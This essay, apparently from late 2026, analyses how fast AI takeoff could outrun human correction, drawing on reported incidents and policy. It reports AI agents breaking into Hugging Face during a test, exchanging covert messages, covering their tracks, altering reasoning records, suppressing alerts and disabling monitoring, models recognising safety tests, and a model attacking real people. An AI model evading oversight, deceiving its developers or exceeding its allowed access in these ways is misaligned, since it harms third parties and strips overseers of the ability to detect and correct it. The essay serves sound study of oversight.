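The leader could also use a temporary advantage to prolong its lead. It could sabotage its rivals' training runs, buy up the supply of new chips or persuade governments to restrict its competitors. A rival three months behind would then take longer to catch up, giving the leader more time to turn its ability into power. Governments might respond by seizing the company, but if its AI were misaligned and they didn't know it, they would be taking over the same dangerous system.

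## How much time would humans need to correct a dangerous system, and how much would they have?

Even a system with a large lead does no harm if people discover that it is misaligned and fix it or shut it down in time. The correction window is the time between the first recognisable sign of danger and the point when correction stops working. Within that window, people have to detect the sign, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it.

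Correcting a dangerous system involves different people working at different speeds. An engineer might notice an odd test result in minutes, but a team might need several weeks to diagnose the problem. A chief executive, a regulator or a legislature may then have to decide what to do, especially if the remedy is to withdraw a product that millions of people use. Carrying out the decision could mean retraining one model or tracking down copies on machines the company doesn't control.

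### When the window becomes too short

Suppose, for illustration, that the first sign of danger appears one year before the point of no return at the normal pace of progress, and that correction takes four months. People then have eight months to spare. If progress is ten times as fast, the window shrinks to 1.2 months but correction still takes four, so it comes too late. At three times the normal pace, the window is exactly four months, and any faster pace leaves too little time.

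Now suppose AI tools speed up half of the correction work by the same factor, while the other half still takes two months.

| Speed-up factor | Correction window | Correction without AI tools | Correction with AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 4 months | 2.7 months |
| 5 | 2.4 months | 4 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 4 months | 2.2 months |

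The tools move the limit from 3 to 5. More generally, let *W* be the length of the window at the normal pace, *H* the part of the correction work that AI can't speed up, and *A* the part that it can. Correction is in time as long as:

speed-up factor ≤ (*W* − *A*) / *H*

In the example, this limit is (12 − 2) / 2 = 5. If the tools did their half of the work instantly, the limit would rise only to 6. Cutting the slow half from two months to one would raise it to 10. The steps that AI can't speed up therefore largely determine how fast a takeoff people can handle.

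The example optimistically assumes that the first attempt at correction works. If it fails and people have to repeat all four jobs, the limit drops to 1.5 without AI tools and 2 with them. The example also assumes a constant pace. If progress keeps accelerating after the first sign, people will have less time than they would at a constant pace.

### Why some of the work stays slow

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that all the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy decides in 20 minutes how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

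The danger comes from speeding up technology while people stay the same. If people also thought and acted ten times as fast, the same events would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this danger to a century in which technology advances at its actual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

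Institutions also add delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A 15-day notice period would use up about 40% of a 1.2-month correction window.

Procedural delays are easier to shorten than the time people need to understand a problem. A government can waive a notice period or decide in advance who may order a shutdown, but it can't make a minister understand an unfamiliar technical problem ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, but think human brains and institutional schedules will still limit how quickly people can make good decisions.

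### How long correction took in 2026

The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how long each step takes in practice. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the dates from a talk by OpenAI. On 8 May, an agent given an impossible task tried and failed to attack one of OpenAI's internal services, but discovered that it could leave files there. Other agents began using the service to exchange messages. OpenAI stepped in on 4 July, after the agents had caused an outage. It deleted their messages and repaired the flaw they had exploited.

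Four days later, the agents found another way to communicate. OpenAI identified the attack on its own systems on 19 July, and realised the next day that the same agents had broken into Hugging Face. Detection and diagnosis had taken 73 days, and the first repair had failed. At ten times the normal pace, AI would have made two years' worth of normal progress in that time. Outside investigators found that the agents had been probing Hugging Face for weeks before the breach, according to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026), so there were probably other missed signs.

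OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that within two days members of Congress had proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. By then, the coming elections had all but ended the chance of legislation before November, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

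On 29 September, 70 days after the disclosure, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that committed the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In October, the White House gave a new task force 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities, according to the same writers' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The assessment is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027, more than six months after the disclosure.

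California went further towards compelling OpenAI to change. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). The lawsuit came 118 days after the disclosure, almost the four months that the illustration allowed for the whole correction, and it only asks a court to order changes. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had already strengthened its safeguards and that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

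We can't tell from one incident how governments would respond to a worse one. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and exposed five customer datasets, so officials had little reason to treat it as an emergency. Politics can also shift after a delay. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for wide-ranging investigations of technology companies. But the new Congress doesn't sit until January, and that date would be the same if takeoff were faster.

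### When does the window close?

People may not know when they have run out of time. Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks that day will probably come well before an AI system openly takes control. It could be the day a company finishes training a misaligned system or deploys it, or people could lose their influence gradually.

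Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could easily come before AI noticeably speeds up economic growth, to perhaps 9% a year or more. The two may require different abilities and different amounts of time. An AI system only has to neutralise the people who could stop it to pass the point of no return, whereas AI has to spread through a huge number of firms to raise world output, and the cost of reorganising them can even lower output at first.

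Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was already too late for others to do much about it. World economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo admits the analogy is loose, and other historical cases might point the other way.

Christiano was not convinced, because he expects AI products to have such short development cycles that companies can use each generation, and raise growth, before a much better one exists. Kokotajlo accepts that growth might speed up first. But the two could come years apart in either order, so a government can't treat ordinary growth as proof that it still has time.

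### Would serious warnings come early enough?

Governments may not act until AI has done serious harm, and Soares expects few systems to be capable of such harm while people can still correct them. Suppose he is wrong, and AI takes a full year of normal progress to pass through this stage, with serious public failures occurring at random times, once every six months on average.

| | Normal pace | Ten times as fast |
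|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the range | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| Chance of at least one serious failure | 86% | 18% |
| Chance of at least two | 59% | 2% |

The last row matters if governments dismiss the first failure as a freak accident. The calculation assumes that the number of failures depends on calendar time, but it might instead depend on how much work AI does. In a fast takeoff, many more copies of the AI would be working, and failures might be ten times as frequent. Warnings would then be as likely as in a slow takeoff, but they would all arrive within about five weeks, leaving little time to respond.

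Fast progress could also mean that no publicly released model falls within the range. If each of a company's releases is five years of normal progress ahead of the last, as in the earlier example, there is only about a one in five chance that any of them falls within a range that spans one year of that progress. The company's internal models would still pass through the range, but outsiders might not see them.

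The Hugging Face incident is evidence that serious failures can happen while systems are still correctable. It is weaker evidence that such failures lead governments to act, since Trump was still calling AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September. Failures also have to become public to have a political effect. California's complaint, as reported by Xinhua, alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

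### Is a fast takeoff its own warning?

A fast takeoff might alarm people even without a disaster. If a company's models made ten years of progress in one, its staff, customers and rivals would probably notice, and some would demand action. If this alarm came two years of normal progress before the point of no return in the illustration, instead of one, the highest manageable speed-up factor would rise from 3 to 6, or from 5 to 11 with AI tools. A tenfold takeoff would then leave 2.4 months for a correction that takes 2.2 months with AI tools.

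Company leaders can act faster than legislatures. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day, and within two weeks OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. The pause followed both general alarm about the pace and further incidents that companies had disclosed by then, including OpenAI agents that had reached US and Australian government websites. Lau and colleagues also report that four subscribers quickly filed a proposed class action alleging that the companies' coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law.

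Alarm about the pace of progress might make people look harder and decide sooner, but they would still have to work out which system is misaligned and what is wrong with it. Alarm might also persuade companies and governments to hurry to avoid falling behind. At the height of the debate in September, Trump promised not to hinder the industry's growth "in any way".

AI could help most with detection and diagnosis. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had disabled certain safeguards during the tests to measure the models' full abilities. Existing tools could therefore probably have prevented some of the delay. Hugging Face used an AI model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the intrusion (*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, 2026).

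Weaker AI systems could also give people practice before the dangerous ones arrive. In an online debate, one participant guessed that having roughly human-level AI for three years before superintelligence would make a takeover about a third as likely. They expected people to recognise the danger, study misaligned systems directly and use the weaker AIs to guard against stronger ones. Another participant answered that experience with weaker systems doesn't guarantee success with the first one strong enough to take over. At ten times the normal pace, three years of progress would take less than four months, leaving people less time to practise.

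Monitoring is useful only if the systems being watched can't interfere with it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone. A government deciding whether to shut down a model also can't safely rely on advice from that model, or from closely related models that may share its faults. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using another developer's model. A government would need to test such a model before an emergency, because testing it during one would use up some of the time available for correction.

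## What could go unseen inside an AI company whose models improve quickly?

People can't correct a dangerous system until someone notices a sign of danger, and in a fast takeoff the first signs may appear only inside the company that built it. Developers use their models before releasing them to the public. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Once a new model can write good code and run experiments, the company's engineers have strong reasons to use it, even while colleagues are still testing its safety.

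A model used inside an AI company can have access that no customer's copy would have. It might edit the code that trains the next model, prepare that model's training data or help run its safety tests. A misaligned model could do lasting damage in any of these jobs. If the law required safety tests only before public release, they would come too late to prevent that damage.

Internal models may also have fewer safeguards than public ones. Alan Chan, lead author of the September paper on intelligence explosions, told reporters that internal models haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude models hacked three companies during tests run without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. Companies sometimes switch safeguards off to measure a model's full abilities, as OpenAI did before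 the Hugging Face attack.

### How far ahead internal models are

In 2025, most researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* thought AI companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Valuations depend on investors believing that a company has a technical lead, so hiding its best work would be expensive. On this view, the gap lasts only as long as it takes to refine and test a model before launch.

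Two cases from 2026 show that staff use models during this period. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to build itself, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, so some version of it was doing development work before customers had it. Anthropic polled its researchers in March about their work with Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April, so they had the model at least a week before the announcement and possibly more than a month before. Neither company said in these statements when internal use began.

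A gap of five weeks matters little at the normal pace of progress. At ten times that pace, five weeks would bring almost a year's worth of normal progress. Governments and the public would then be judging AI by models that far behind, even if the company released every model as soon as it had finished testing it.

Companies might also start keeping their best models to themselves. Davidson told Transformer that once internal AI does most of the research, secrecy could become the normal way to protect a lead. According to *AI Isn't Just Improving*, 17 of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected the most advanced systems for coding or AI research to be increasingly reserved for internal or government use. But a company that withholds its best model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether companies were holding models back. In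 *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) described an October 2026 report on automated AI research as "a rare look" at the companies' work.

### More work than people can check

A company's own staff could also miss a problem because their models produce so much work. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. If engineers once spent an hour a day reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much would take their whole working day.

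Lermen estimates how much more 10,000 AI researchers could write than 1,000 people could read. If each AI produces about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second around the clock, together they produce 10 million tokens a second, or nearly 10^12 a day. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through 600 million words a week, or roughly 10^8 a day. The AIs would therefore produce about 10,000 times as much as the people could read.

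If a token averages three-quarters of a word, the agents would write about 7,600 words for every word the thousand people could read, or about 25 novels for every page. Lermen assumes that other agents use the computing power whenever one is waiting for a result, and that there is enough of it for everyone's experiments, so these figures could easily be too high. But a thousandth of this output would still be more than seven times what the people could read.

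Lermen expects growth in computing capacity alone to raise the ratio to a million to one after four years. A software intelligence explosion could raise it faster. In the earlier growth example with an *r* of 1.2, software becomes 1,000 times as efficient in about six months. If the company used all of that gain to run more agents, the ratio would rise from about ten thousand to one to ten million to one in that time.

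Reading a random sample of work logs is a good way to find common faults but a poor way to find rare ones. Suppose the agents produce ten million logs a day and people read 3,000 of them. If one log in a thousand contains a certain fault, the readers have a 95% chance of seeing it on the first day. If only ten of the ten million contain it, the daily chance is 0.3%, and they would need about 230 days to have an even chance of seeing it. Missing rare faults matters because a single act of sabotage could be enough to corrupt the next model.

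### Can AI check the work of AI?

An AI monitor could read all ten million logs and pass only the suspicious ones to people, but people could keep up only if false alarms were very rare. Suppose the monitor catches nine of the ten dangerous logs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. That would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day, and checking them at ten minutes each would take more than 2,000 full-time staff. If the monitor flagged only 0.01% of the harmless logs, about 20 people could check them.

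Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation, which found that people check less once a system has been right a few times. Lermen expects false alarms to make people complacent too. People can also lose track of work they have handed over. One Anthropic employee wrote that, on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

The evidence on how much AI reviewers catch is mixed. Anthropic has Claude check every proposed change to its code. When the company applied this review to past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, because those bugs had got past some very good engineers, but the review would still have missed the other two-thirds. These bugs were also honest mistakes, whereas a misaligned model might deliberately write harmful code that looks harmless.

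Catching deception depends partly on reading a model's reasoning. Monitors typically look at both an agent's actions and the text in which it plans them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible during the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Lermen adds that some new methods let a model think without writing readable text. An AI told to make models more efficient might adopt such a method and so remove one of the main ways to check its successors.

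Investigators faced this problem in the July incident at OpenAI. Sam Manning, one of Chan's co-authors, said that the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the record of their reasoning. Gioino reported that Chan called the AI tools investigators used to go through the records "super, super unreliable". AI reviewers can probably handle the volume of work, but it is much less clear that they can catch a model that is trying to mislead them.

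### Tests that the model recognises

Testing a model before release avoids some of these difficulties, because a small team can study it in situations they designed. But a test shows how a model normally behaves only if the model acts the same way when it thinks it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

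Suppose such a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. If suspecting a test made no difference to its behavior, evaluators could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. But if it suspected a test in 960 of the runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't, and from those evaluators couldn't rule out, at the same confidence level, that it misbehaves as often as 7% of the time.

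The 96% figure doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. A model that had the same suspicion during ordinary work would have no reason to behave better in a test. The danger is greater if it can tell tests from ordinary work. Lermen cites a 2025 experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, it would have ranked them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

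Anthropic looks for test awareness inside the model as well as in what it writes. In 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed as a result. There is some evidence for the older Mythos Preview, which misbehaved modestly more often when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of awareness. Those signs were present in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned a test in only about 1%.

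A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise at the UK institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model appears to believe the situation is simulated.

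Test awareness tends to rise with ability, so a slow takeoff wouldn't prevent it. But a slow takeoff would give researchers more time to build more realistic tests and learn how much test awareness matters. In a fast takeoff, each new model could recognise the tests its developers had designed for the previous one.

### Two outcomes at OpenAI

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took more than two months to understand what its agents were doing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

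The public learned of the attack partly because the victim was another company. Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken in, and OpenAI then said that the agents were its own. If they had attacked only OpenAI's systems, the public would have depended on OpenAI to report it. OpenAI let outsiders investigate after the damage was done. A small team spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), which was enough to reconstruct much of what happened.

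Two months later, OpenAI's tests caught a problem before release. The company cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra when the model fell short of its safety and alignment standards, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

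This is good evidence that alignment tests can still find serious faults, and that a company will sometimes cancel a launch because of them. It doesn't show how many faults the tests miss. Cancelling the launch protected customers, but it didn't necessarily end the model's use inside OpenAI. If AI progress were ten times faster, a two-month delay would set a company back by twenty months of progress at today's pace, so it would be under more pressure to decide that a model was good enough.

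### Outsiders inside the companies

OpenAI says that reporting risks and incidents isn't enough, and that the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems drive research inside AI companies, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to give outside evaluators access.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

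METR had this kind of access when it assessed Anthropic's pace of progress. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The team could compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, but said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public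 report understated the acceleration overall.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial in itself, but companies use thresholds like 2 to decide when to take more precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

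METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing, and to an argument that overlooked how much AI might speed up research before AI could do all of the research itself.

Redactions limit what everyone else can learn. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, because publishing a company's best methods could make a takeoff faster. But the redactions leave the public relying on the judgement of a few people at METR, some of whom disagreed with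 each other.

Delay may become a bigger problem than secrecy. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, 113 days later. If progress were ten times faster than normal, those models would have been about three years of normal progress out of date by then. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to regularly assess whole companies instead of single models. This suits internal deployment better because there may be no release to assess. But to keep up with a fast takeoff, evaluators would need to watch continuously and report within days.

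### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in directly covering developers' internal use of their own frontier models. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public doesn't see the summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests.

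SB 53 requires developers to publish a detailed report on each new frontier model only when they make the model available to others. A company that used a model purely for its own research wouldn't have to publish one. It would still have to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law also protects certain employees who report such dangers.

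SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. By Kaplan's account, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, so they fall outside the definition unless the law counts some training that Kaplan left out. Better algorithms are therefore making models more capable without bringing them under the law, and a software intelligence explosion would greatly speed this up.

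The European Union sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Developers can sign its code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life and reporting serious incidents, but they generally don't have to give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model until they put it on the European market. The Act largely doesn't cover models used only for internal work that isn't essential to providing a product or service to others.

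Both sets of rules are based on the assumption that a few weeks or months make little difference. If progress were ten times as fast, California would receive one summary for every two and a half years of normal progress, and a company that took the full 15 days to report an incident would make five months of normal progress before reporting it.

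## Could software progress be fast while deployment and its dangers stay slow?

A model can become far more capable inside one company without changing how any hospital, factory or army works. Some researchers conclude that people would have time to correct a dangerous system even if software improved very quickly. Their argument has four parts:

- An ability that exists in a laboratory is not yet in use in the world.
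- Experiments, hardware, regulation, trust and organisational habits slow its use, and better software does little to hurry them.
- AI gains power and does harm through use.
- People therefore keep their time to correct it, however fast models improve.

The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. In a talk of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products around it, early users try the products, and then people, organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. The last is the least predictable because it often needs many parties to agree. Air traffic control,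 for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor think all this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because the limits lie outside the AI system. But in a footnote to their September 2025 guide to the essay, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. That is a large concession, because self-improvement would drive a fast takeoff. They also said in the guide that AI was nowhere close to it. Eleven months later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work. Other sceptics doubt that AI-driven research will compound at all (see Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*), but the argument about deployment doesn't depend on whether it does.

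### One slow step

Anthropic takes self-improvement much more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do, yet it accepts a good part of their point. Its essay *When AI builds itself* appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

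1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a hospital needs 20 months to bring a new diagnostic program into use: eight months to write it, two to train the staff and ten to get approval. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the total falls to 12.8 months, so the process is only 1.6 times as fast. If AI did both the writing and the training instantly, the ten months for approval would remain, and the process would be twice as fast. No further improvement in AI could help unless it shortened the approval.

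Anthropic gives examples of steps that intelligence can't shorten. Learning the effects of taking a drug for decades takes decades, and a constitution fixes the date of an election. Anthropic therefore doesn't expect self-improving AI to change industry or government immediately, even if "the laboratory upstream runs at the speed of compute".

The law doesn't predict whether the slow steps will stay the same. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposing view, that very capable systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that delay their own deployment. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, however, Technologik suspects that better capabilities will remove fewer barriers than people assume.

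Whether deployment stays slow probably depends on what is delaying it. AI could remove most delays caused by a shortage of skilled work, such as the wait to connect a new program to a bank's old databases. It could do much less about delays that exist because somebody has to watch a patient for two years or because voters have to agree.

### How long is the lag?

Early studies of AI at work had mixed results. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, GPT-4 helped consultants with tasks within its abilities but made their work substantially worse on other tasks. Research on the Danish labour market found that AI had minimal economic impact up to early 2024.

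All of these results come from older and much weaker systems, so they are poor evidence of how much AI helps today. They do fit what economists call the productivity J-curve, in which a new general-purpose technology brings little measurable gain until firms have invested for a long time in the changes that make it useful. But the early part of that curve looks much the same whether or not the technology later transforms the economy.

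Even where AI clearly speeds up part of the work, other steps can hold back the results. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more new ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue.

Medicine has some of the longest delays. If a new drug needed three years of clinical trials during a takeoff in which AI progressed ten times faster than normal, AI would make 30 years of normal progress before the trials ended.

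AI researchers have expected a long lag. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey whose median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that full automation of labour would come only in 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 104 years in a survey a year earlier, so it would be unwise to rely on either figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because people can have access to a capability without using it for anything important. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. They also point out that after its quick start, ChatGPT took about another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million.

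Both examples are weaker now. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing them automatically. A product update thus removed a delay that might have seemed to reflect lasting human habits.

There is some evidence that AI's useful effects lag behind its abilities, and in fields such as medicine the lag is likely to last for years. But these are lawful activities, in which somebody has to test, approve or decide to buy the result.

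### Does harm have to wait?

An attacker can skip most of those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, writing in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

They use slow diffusion mainly to argue about jobs and economic growth. They do say in their guide that risks arise when AI is deployed rather than when it is developed, so people needn't worry as much about the speed of development. But their case about safety rests on other claims. They think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. They also want society to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They say explicitly that a reader can accept their economic views and reject their views on safety.

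Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent for resilience comes from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers had these tools too, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing, and the tools became a standard part of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could follow the same course, though they expect a rough transition for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

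Defences have to spread through the same slow organisations as everything else. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones. Anthropic says the bottleneck has already shifted from finding flaws to repairing them. Suppose a hospital takes two months to adopt each new defence while attackers adopt new tools at once. If AI progress were ten times faster than normal, the attackers would be 20 months of normal progress ahead.

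Some other reasons for optimism require fast diffusion. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to map the arguments that guests on a popular podcast made about AI risk. One guest, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, expected each person to have an AI assistant that would block manipulative AI systems like a spam filter and be at least as smart as they were. He also expected breakthroughs to spread through the industry quickly enough that nobody kept a decisive lead. If diffusion is slow, most people will have an assistant much weaker than the system trying to manipulate them. LeCun's optimism therefore assumes faster diffusion than Narayanan's does, which makes it hard to rely on both.

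Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people can't control superintelligence permanently. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree mainly about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover from a failure. Slow adoption by businesses doesn't settle either question.

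How widely a technology must be used before it confers power depends on the kind of power. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured countries that could spread a technology through their economies, rather than those that pioneered it. This counts against the idea that the leading AI company or country will automatically dominate. But Ding's cases concern economic strength built up over a long time. A system that could disable an opponent's computers would gain a great deal of power from one use.

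Several of the most serious dangers need no diffusion at all:

- **Hacking.** A model can attack any computer it can reach over a network, whether or not the owner has ever bought an AI product. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in a test. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* names two more incidents that came to light later, one involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, and the other an Australian government health portal.
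- **Corrupting a successor.** This can happen entirely inside the developer.
- **Manipulating staff.** A model needs to persuade only a few people with the right passwords, and those people already work with it.

Other dangers need deployment but very little diffusion. If 1% of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users let a model operate their computers, a rate of adoption economists would barely notice, the model would have access to about 12 million machines.

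The argument is much stronger for dangers that depend on physical things. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that no text can fully convey. Governments can make each of these harder to get. An AI system would likewise need factories to replace human workers with robots, and people would see the factories being built.

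### Four combinations

Capability growth and diffusion can each be fast or slow, which gives four possible futures.

| | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow capability growth** | People have the most time to find faults, and both attack and defence change slowly | The public meets faults early, in weak systems, but jobs and institutions change quickly |
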